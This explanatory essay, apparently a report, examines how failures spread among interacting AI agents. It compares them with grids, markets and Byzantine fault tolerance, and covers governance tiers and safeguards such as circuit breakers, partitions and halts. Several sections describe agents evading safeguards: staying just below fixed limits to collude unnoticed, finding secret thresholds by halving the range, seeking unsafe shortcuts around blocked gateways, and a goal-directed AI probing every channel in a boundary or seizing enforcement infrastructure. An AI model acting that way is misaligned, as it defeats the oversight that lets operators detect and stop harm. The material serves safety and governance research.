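An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose every agent is equally likely to begin with A or B. When two agents choose differently, the one that chose B switches to A half the time, but the one that chose A switches to B only 40% of the time. Each mismatched pair then adds 0.1 users of A on average, so the population drifts towards A. Asking a thousand new agents for their first choice would show an even split, because the bias affects only how agents respond to a mismatch.

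The researchers then added agents that always chose a different name, whatever the others did. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the rest abandoned the established name. The share needed ranged from about 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the names involved, so a result for one model is a poor guide to another.

The game rewarded agents only for agreeing, which made a shared convention much easier to reach than it would be among agents with real tasks and competing owners. The experiment did not include separate owners, but its results still suggest that one company running many copies of an agent could shift how other companies' agents behave.

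### When one owner can no longer stop the system

The Australian framework grew out of an earlier Gradient Institute report about agents that a single organisation controls. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) described six ways for such systems to fail:

- One agent's error passes to the next.
- Agents misread or lose information when they communicate.
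- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents give way to a majority that is wrong.
- Agents make wrong assumptions about what others know or intend.
- Agents that each pursue a sensible goal produce a poor result together.

The 2026 report extends this list to agents that cross organisational boundaries. It sorts systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In the first tier, one organisation runs every agent and can test the whole system or switch it off. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers on an online marketplace do, but each controls only its own agents. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority, and an organisation may not know who runs the agent it is dealing with.

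Moving from one tier to the next changes what people can do after a failure starts. Each company's records cover only its own side of an exchange, so an investigator may be unable to reconstruct the whole sequence. Some actions also become hard to reverse. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it signs a deal for more than $10,000.

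The AWS program that deleted DynamoDB's address also relied on a check that had gone out of date. But AWS owned every part of that system and could restore the address itself. The company buying servers would have to ask the seller, who may already have shipped them, or go through the marketplace's dispute process.

### What has happened and what people expect

The failures in the two reports rest on very different kinds of evidence.

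| Failure | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Agents accept a false record as fact | Happened without planning | Four agents, one operator |
| An exchange has no end | Happened after a researcher set it up | Two agents, one laboratory |
| Similar models make the same mistakes | Measured | Models answering questions separately |
| Agents give way to a wrong majority | Measured | Groups that researchers assembled |
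| Agents exhaust a shared resource | Simulated | Imaginary fisheries and pastures |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high | Simulated for language models, observed for other pricing software | German petrol stations |
| Harmful instructions spread between organisations | Attempts observed, spread only argued | Posts on Moltbook |
| Two organisations read one record differently | Argued | Invented coffee order |
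| Buyers' agents all change seller at once | Argued | Invented insurance or energy market |

The petrol stations provide the best evidence of harm among programs with separate owners. Reid and colleagues cite a study of local markets with two or three stations, where profit margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing software. The programs could not communicate with one another and did not use language models, but each could learn from its rivals' prices that undercutting them was unprofitable. No program broke down, and the owners profited at drivers' expense, so no owner had a reason to correct the problem.

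In the simulated fisheries and pastures, language models with neutral instructions usually used up a renewable resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. But the researchers wrote both the rules and the instructions, and the simulations did not include the monitoring, quotas and penalties that, as Reid and colleagues note, people have used to keep real common resources going.

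No one has yet tested the argument about buyers. Suppose three insurers have 1,000 customers each and one cuts its price by 1%. If 5% of its rivals' customers notice and switch, it gains 100 customers. If all customers use agents that always choose the cheapest offer, it gains 2,000 at once. It may then raise its price to cope with the demand, which would send all 3,000 customers to another insurer. The reasoning is sound if agents consider only price and can switch freely, but year-long contracts would prevent most of this movement.

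Some studies model what might happen in larger networks. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes patterns of harm that could arise among many interacting systems. Such scenarios can help people decide what to look for, but they do not show that the harm occurs or how likely it is.

Threshold models of fault propagation have a similar limit, because their predictions depend on thresholds that nobody seems to have measured for agents with different owners. In these models, an agent fails once enough of the agents it relies on have failed. Suppose 100 agents all rely on one another. The first fails by itself, the second fails once one other has failed, the third once two others have, and so on, until all 100 have failed. If the second agent could withstand one more failure, only the first agent would fail. The average threshold is almost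 the same in both cases, so a model can predict either outcome unless the individual thresholds are known.

Nobody appears to have published a distribution of failure sizes for an ecosystem of AI agents. Blackout researchers were able to compare their models with records of 427 real blackouts. For AI agents, there are only a few striking cases, and their losses, which include hours of wasted work, tokens and a broken email account, have no common unit.

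A small number of cases may not reveal a heavy tail. Suppose failure sizes follow the power law with α equal to 2, so that one failure in ten is more than ten times the minimum size. A researcher who recorded ten failures would have a 35% chance of seeing none that large. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure more than a hundred times the minimum size would require about 300 records, collected without favouring the dramatic ones.

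Reid and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents record harm only after it becomes public, and that companies have reputational reasons to keep quiet about failures they catch internally. The unreported failures include small ones that stopped early, so the databases favour failures that grew. A researcher would need to count both kinds to learn how often a failure grows.

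## Which engineering lessons carry over to AI agents

Nobody has records of how often failures among AI agents grow, so predicting them requires reasoning from older systems. Some engineering lessons apply to agents almost unchanged, but others depend on properties that agents lack.

### Normal accident theory applied to AI

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) applied Perrow's theory to AI before today's language-model agents existed. It argued that many AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions. People cannot fully trace how a machine-learning system reaches its output, which makes its interactions hard to foresee, and networked systems often act faster than an operator can intervene. Competition adds to the danger, because a company or army that slows its systems down for safety may lose to one that does not.

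Opacity also makes it harder to learn from near misses. At Three Mile Island, the staff could have recognized the hot pipe as a warning. Maas pointed out that with some AI systems nobody may know what a near miss would look like, so a good safety record may be weak evidence about the size of an eventual failure. He expected less trouble where people act slowly on a system's output, or where everyone involved wants it to be safe. He suggested looser coupling, limits on speed and autonomy, shared incident reports and a variety of designs, but called these remedies largely speculative.

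*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reduces the theory to a trade-off in which decentralizing a system loosens its coupling but makes it more complex, while centralizing it tightens its coupling but makes it simpler. Clearing houses fit this rule because they replaced a tangle of debts with one hub that every member relies on. Spain's rooftop solar panels don't fit it, because they made the grid more complex without loosening its coupling.

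Whether a group of agents is prone to normal accidents therefore depends on how its owners connect it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly cautions that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI system has to describe the interactions that matter in it. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) gives an invented example. One agent doubles the capacity of a slow database. A second sees spare capacity and starts merging database servers, while a third sends more traffic to them. Two minutes later the database is down, and no agent has logged an error. The interaction is dangerous because three agents control one resource and no rule decides which goes first. A single owner could let only one agent change the capacity, but three separate owners would have to negotiate such a rule.

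An owner might instead add another agent to manage the conflict. But Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) explains that a controller that can handle more situations has to be more complex itself, a principle known as Ashby's Law. The added complexity makes the system harder for people to understand when it reaches a state the controller cannot handle.

### Six properties compared

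| Property | Earlier cases | AI agents | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure | Parts mostly stop or disconnect | Agents often continue and give plausible wrong answers | Spare copies help only if they fail separately and something checks their answers |
| What spreads | Load and financial losses, which have limits | Beliefs, which agents can copy without limit, and load on computers | Load shedding works for computers but not for beliefs |
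| Adaptation | Relays follow fixed rules, but traders change their behaviour | Agents may change their behaviour to avoid a halt | Markets are a better guide than grids |
| Wiring | Mapped in grids, partly hidden in finance | Forms while the agents work | Boundaries are more useful than maps |
| Recovery | Restarts are slow, and equipment may be damaged | Owners can pause and restore agents, but not always undo their actions | Delay or check the actions that nobody can reverse |
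| Institutions | Grid operators, central banks and exchanges can step in | No settled counterpart | Safeguards that need a central authority have nobody to run them |

### Wrong answers instead of silence

Most equipment in the blackouts failed by disconnecting. Operators can usually detect a part that has stopped, and other parts can work around it. But agents can fail and keep running. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) studied agents that encountered harmless errors in their environment, when nobody was attacking or misleading them. It found unsafe behaviour across model providers, sizes and capability levels, and users couldn't easily tell whether an agent had done harm during a task.

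Computer scientists distinguish a crash fault, in which a unit stops, from a Byzantine fault, in which it may behave arbitrarily, for example by sending different messages to different units. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

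Three generals cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will agree on a plan if one is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order to attack, and the second reports that his own order was to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent two different orders. He must attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who received the order to retreat must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

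With four generals, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received and follows the majority of the three reports he then has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still have two correct reports. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision, retreating if there is no majority.

Coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If six generals could cope with two traitors, then three could cope with one by each playing the part of two of the six, which is impossible. Under the method that Lamport and colleagues give, the number of messages grows quickly with the number of traitors. Four generals, enough for one traitor, exchange nine messages to agree on one order, and seven generals, enough for two, exchange 156.

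The theorem assumes that f stays small as the group grows. Agents that share a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) break this assumption, because an input that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the rest. A group of ten can tolerate three faulty members. If ten agents used unrelated models and each independently went wrong on 1% of inputs, four or more would go wrong together on about two inputs in a million. Ten copies that always responded alike would all go wrong on 1% of inputs, about 5,000 times as often. Real copies vary somewhat with their instructions and chance, so the true figure lies in between.

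He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, account for this problem in a safeguard for agents that manage cloud services. In one of their examples, an agent deletes a database's only restore points because it misreads a folder name. A conventional agreement protocol would copy that command to every machine, since it checks only that the machines do the same thing. He and Yu instead send each proposed change to several reviewing agents with different models and roles. Without evidence to the contrary, they assume that reviewers from one model family may all fail together. On invented test cases, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3% and added a few seconds per change. He and Yu were testing their own system, and these results leave out cases whose safety was ambiguous.

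*The Six Sigma Agent* treats a model's errors as crash faults, and tolerating f crash faults takes 2f + 1 agents. A wrong answer is not a crash, but that number also works for wrong answers if a trusted program collects one answer from each agent and takes the majority, because no agent can then send different answers to different peers. The vote still fails if more than f agents make the same mistake.

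Some experiments seem to beat the theorem, partly because they test only particular traitors, while the theorem's guarantee must hold against any possible one. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language-model agents coped with malicious peers on school mathematics problems even when six in seven were malicious. The choice of task also matters, because an honest agent can check an answer against the mathematics problem itself and ignore its peers, whereas a lieutenant has nothing to check an order against.

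Agents can also fail to agree when none is a traitor. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on any number that one of them had proposed at the start. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and the success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failures were stalls, which are easier to notice than wrong answers. The agents used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The larger succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%, so stronger models might do much better. Warning the agents that traitors might be present lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none.

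Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards for agent networks: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. They also rely on independence, expecting the layers to be robust enough together if their failures are largely uncorrelated. But several layers would use AI, for example to judge whether an agent had fulfilled a contract, and an AI judge may share the agents' errors.

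They would also give every agent a cryptographic identity, which would let it sign its messages. Lamport and colleagues proved that if nobody can forge a signed message, loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are. Signatures would stop an agent from misreporting what another had written, but many agents could still sign the same false statement.

### Load, losses and beliefs

When a power line trips, the other lines take over the power it was carrying, and a bank can lose through its loans only what it has lent. By contrast, an agent can pass on a false claim without losing it, and each reader receives the whole claim. If ten banks share a loss of 100 equally, each bears 10, but ten agents that read a false claim may all believe it completely.

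The main argument for dense connections in finance therefore fails for beliefs. Links between banks help when they spread a moderate loss thinly, but a false belief doesn't shrink when agents share it. Links between agents do carry corrections as well as errors. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, for example, one agent warned another about a suspicious request. Boundaries that block false claims can therefore block useful warnings too.

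Copying can also make one source look like many. An agent that reads a claim in five places may count five confirmations, even if four of the writers copied the first. Tomašev and colleagues propose recording the origin of each decision in a log that nobody can alter. In the AI Village, an agent or overseer who checked such a log would have seen that an agent had just created the empty file for the contact list at another agent's request.

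They also suggest charging agents that fill a shared database with repetition. The fee would rise with a new entry's similarity to verified entries, so an entry that was 95% redundant would incur a high fee. This should reduce clutter, but it is a poor defence against false beliefs. An invented fact resembles nothing in the database, so the agent adding it would pay a low fee unless a separate check caught the error, while an agent that independently confirmed a true fact would pay a high one.

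Demand for computing behaves much more like load on a grid. A server that can answer 1,000 requests a second has the same limit whether people or agents send them, and agents that repeat failed requests can keep it overloaded. Load shedding, retry budgets and randomly varied waits between retries should therefore work for agents much as they do for other software. *Looking Forward* (2025) compares cascades among agents with those in power grids and recommends redundancy to contain them, which is good advice for overloaded services. The paper also recommends that a planning agent not rely on a model's output until the output has passed checks, which is better advice for dealing with false beliefs.

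Agents that share a belief can also cause a surge in demand by acting on it at the same time. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes this kind of herding among agents that trade electricity on a future grid. If 100,000 household agents use the same price forecast, and each switches on a two-kilowatt appliance when the forecast predicts cheap power, demand rises by 200 megawatts at once. Each agent has followed its instructions, and the forecast may have been right before they all acted on it.

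### Agents that react to the safeguard

A protective relay responds to the same reading in the same way every time, and a power line cannot change its behaviour to avoid a trip. Traders can act in anticipation of a trading halt, and in January 2016 some Chinese investors may have hurried to sell because they expected one. Like traders, agents that plan or learn can change their behaviour when they expect a safeguard to trigger.

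The circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose would respond in steps. If transactions between agents rose suddenly, or one group used an unusual share of resources, the first step might be higher fees or slower service for the agents involved. The last step would pause all non-essential activity until someone had explained the anomaly. Steps suit agents better than a single limit because a mild early response interferes less with other agents.

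Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to slow their transactions just enough to stay below a fixed limit. That is what the operator wants if the limit protects a server from too many requests. But if the limit is meant to detect misconduct such as collusion, agents can stay below it and keep colluding unnoticed.

They therefore recommend secret limits that change over time, because an agent could soon work out a fixed limit. Suppose a breaker stops any agent that sends more than a secret number of messages a minute, somewhere between 1 and 1,000. An agent could find the number in about ten tries by adjusting its rate to halve the range each time. If the number changes often, what the agent has learned goes out of date. Overseers can also treat a series of halts as a reason to investigate.

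Secrecy also harms honest participants. During the flash crash, many firms stopped trading when they reached private limits, so sellers could not know that buyers were about to disappear. Overseers of agents could publish what a halt will do and how long it will last, and keep only the trigger secret.

### Connections that form on the spot

Engineers can list a grid's lines and generators and check what would happen after the loss of each one, but nobody can make such a list for agents that find one another while they work. Moltbook, the social network for agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, according to Shapira and colleagues. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) sorts markets of agents by whether someone designed them and how freely they connect to the human economy. It predicts that if nobody intervenes, a market will grow without a design and with no real boundary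 between it and the human economy.

In this respect, networks of agents are more like the banks of 2008 and the trading firms of 2010, whose connections were largely hidden, than like a transmission grid.

Overseers can set boundaries between agents without mapping every connection among them. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a market into compartments, so that an agent that runs code could not directly call one that holds data and would have to send its request through a slow, monitored gateway. A market of 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs of agents, but if it is divided into ten compartments, overseers have only 45 pairs of compartments to watch. Agents within a compartment could still mislead one another.

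The gateways between compartments would become hubs, with the weaknesses of other hubs, and each compartment would need to keep working alone. When Europe's grid separated from Iberia, the larger part was safe but the smaller part lost power. Agents add a difficulty that power lines do not, because a closed gateway looks like an ordinary error to an agent, and *Agent Meltdowns* warns of agents that look for unsafe shortcuts when something blocks their task. Engineers would have to test whether agents stop at a partition or try to get around it before relying on it.

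A complete record of interactions would help investigators, but it does not settle what caused a failure. The exchange recorded every E-mini trade on 6 May 2010, and researchers who studied those records still disagreed about the cause. Automated investigators may not do better. *EAIR* (2026), which examines risks from interacting agents inside companies, notes earlier findings that even strong models are unreliable at identifying which agent or step caused a task to fail.

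### Pausing agents and undoing their actions

Agents are much easier to restart than a power grid. Their owners can stop them, save their memory and files, and restore an earlier copy within minutes. Investigators can also rerun a copy with one message changed to see whether the failure still happens, which nobody could do with Three Mile Island or the flash crash. They may have to repeat the test many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

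An agent's actions outside the system, such as making payments, sending emails and deleting files, may be hard or impossible to reverse, and restoring the agent from a saved copy can make things worse. If an agent pays an invoice at 9:05 and its owner then restores the copy from 9:00, the restored agent has no record of the payment and may pay again.

Restored agents may also pick up the old error again. If the four agents in the AI Village had gone back to a saved copy while the misleading file stayed in their shared folder, they could have found it and restarted their search. An operator has to clean the agents and everything they share at the same time, much as AWS's engineers had to empty the queues before the lease manager could recover. Few companies may be ready to do this. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) lists having no way to roll back changes among the typical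 failures of large fleets of agents.

Tomašev and colleagues want authorised overseers to be able to stop any agent, along with every task it has handed to others, and to resume the work safely if the halt proves unnecessary. A company can build this for its own agents, but if one of them has hired another company's agent, stopping the first does not stop the second unless both companies have agreed on a common signal.

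They would also have people approve agents' outputs before these affect the real world, but they acknowledge that the volume could overwhelm the reviewers. If 1,000 agents each made ten important decisions a day and a person needed one minute to review each, reviewing them would occupy about 21 people full time. A short delay takes less staff time. If an agent sends 600 emails an hour and each is held for ten minutes, halting the agent can still stop the last 100 from going out. The delay loosens the coupling between the agent and the world, but it is useless for work that cannot wait.

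### Who can step in

In most of the earlier cases, somebody had authority over all or much of the system. The Federal Reserve could lend to AIG, the Chicago exchange could halt E-mini trading, and the FAA could stop every departure. No one has established authority of this kind over agents on the open internet. Model providers come closest, since a provider can cut off every agent that uses its service. But it cannot stop agents that use a rival's model or a downloaded copy of a model.

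*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that in high-risk uses, an AI system and the people who deploy it must together work as a high reliability organisation. This advice is reasonable for each owner but hard to extend to a group of owners. An aircraft carrier's crew trains together and has one chain of command, while the owners of two agents that meet online may not know who the other is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that divided responsibility can provide useful checks when everyone knows who may intervene, but becomes a weakness when nobody is responsible for the gaps.

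Tomašev and colleagues propose filling the gaps with legal liability, technical standards, international agreements and insurance. Insurance has the weakness that ruined AIG, which had sold protection against losses that came all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 owners, each with a 1% chance of losing 100 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about 1,000 a year and rarely more than twice that. If one flaw in a shared model causes all the losses, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 100,000 in the remaining year. An insurer would have to limit how many of its customers rely on the same model, or hold far more money in reserve.

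Agents would also have to deposit a bond before taking on risky tasks and lose it if they caused harm through malice or negligence. The bond resembles the margin that clearing houses collect, and it could also turn out to be too small. Einar Aas's margin didn't cover the losses on the position he had built up, and other clearing house members had to pay the rest.

An institution also needs the will and the means to enforce its rules. Spain had rules on reactive power, but conventional generators that fell short paid no penalty. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar danger in markets for agents, where careful agents may cost more to run and lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. They also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of the central infrastructure that enforces the rules. Whoever controlled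 it could then turn the safeguards against the people they protect.

### Failures in which nothing stops working

All these comparisons treat a failure as something that goes wrong during normal work. A single capable AI system that pursued a wrong goal would not fit this definition, because it could run for years without an outage and with excellent measured availability. Spare copies, automatic restarts and the ability to keep working when a supplier fails would all make it harder to stop.

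Partitions would also be weaker against such a system. Suppose a boundary has 100 channels and each has a 1% chance of being left open by mistake. A random fault that reaches one channel has a 1% chance of getting through, while a system that tries every channel has a 63% chance of finding at least one open. Baran's condition that damage strikes each element independently would no longer hold.

Safety engineering carries over to AI agents better than reliability engineering does. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Leveson's approach to AI, starts from the losses people want to prevent and works back to the system states that could lead to them. This works even if every component does what its designers intended. For example, an engineer can limit how much money any single agent may transfer, even without knowing what goal the agent might pursue.

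Agents that cooperate toward a harmful goal pose the same kind of problem. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) cites earlier work that divides the risks of interacting agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Outages and cascades mostly fall under miscoordination. The pricing programs at German petrol stations kept prices high and steady, so a circuit breaker that looked for sudden changes would have found none. Tomašev and colleagues propose searching transaction records for signs of price-fixing and confiscating the bonds of agents that break the rules. They acknowledge that agents can reach the same result without communicating, which leaves much less evidence.

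Similarity also affects AI agents differently. If copies of one model share a wrong goal, their agreement helps them pursue it, and people lose the warning that a dispute between different agents might have given.

### The faults that no inquiry covers

Official inquiries are much more common after cascading failures than after contained faults. A presidential commission investigated Three Mile Island, and expert panels investigated the blackouts of 2003 and 2025. Power lines also trip on ordinary days, but the remaining lines carry the load and few people outside the control room hear of it.

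The reports therefore explain how failures spread, but not how often they do. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 faults in ten years, and the first contains 990 of them while the second contains 900. Investigators write reports only on the faults that spread, ten in the first network and 100 in the second. Someone who read ten reports about each network could not tell that faults spread ten times as often in the second. The reports also leave out the times when safeguards worked. The relays that spread the 2003 blackout had probably stopped many faults on other days.

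There is even less of a record of agent failures, and known failures can be hard to classify. Amazon's shopping website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents described a trend of incidents linked to changes engineers had made with AI tools, while Amazon said that only one incident directly involved such tools and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause. A database could count several of these outages as AI failures, or one, or none.

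Aviation shows how much investigators can learn from the failures that get attention. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits part of the improvement in air safety to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which works out the causes of crashes. But crash investigations cannot show how many faults crews dealt with in flight.

The monitoring that Tomašev and colleagues propose could supply that count for agents. They want shared databases of incidents and vulnerabilities, open only to vetted overseers and approved monitoring systems so that nobody exploits the information. If the databases also recorded every fault that a halt or a gateway stopped, overseers could calculate what share of faults spread. Outside researchers would need at least the totals to check that figure, since the companies and regulators that run the safeguards have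 an interest in reporting success.
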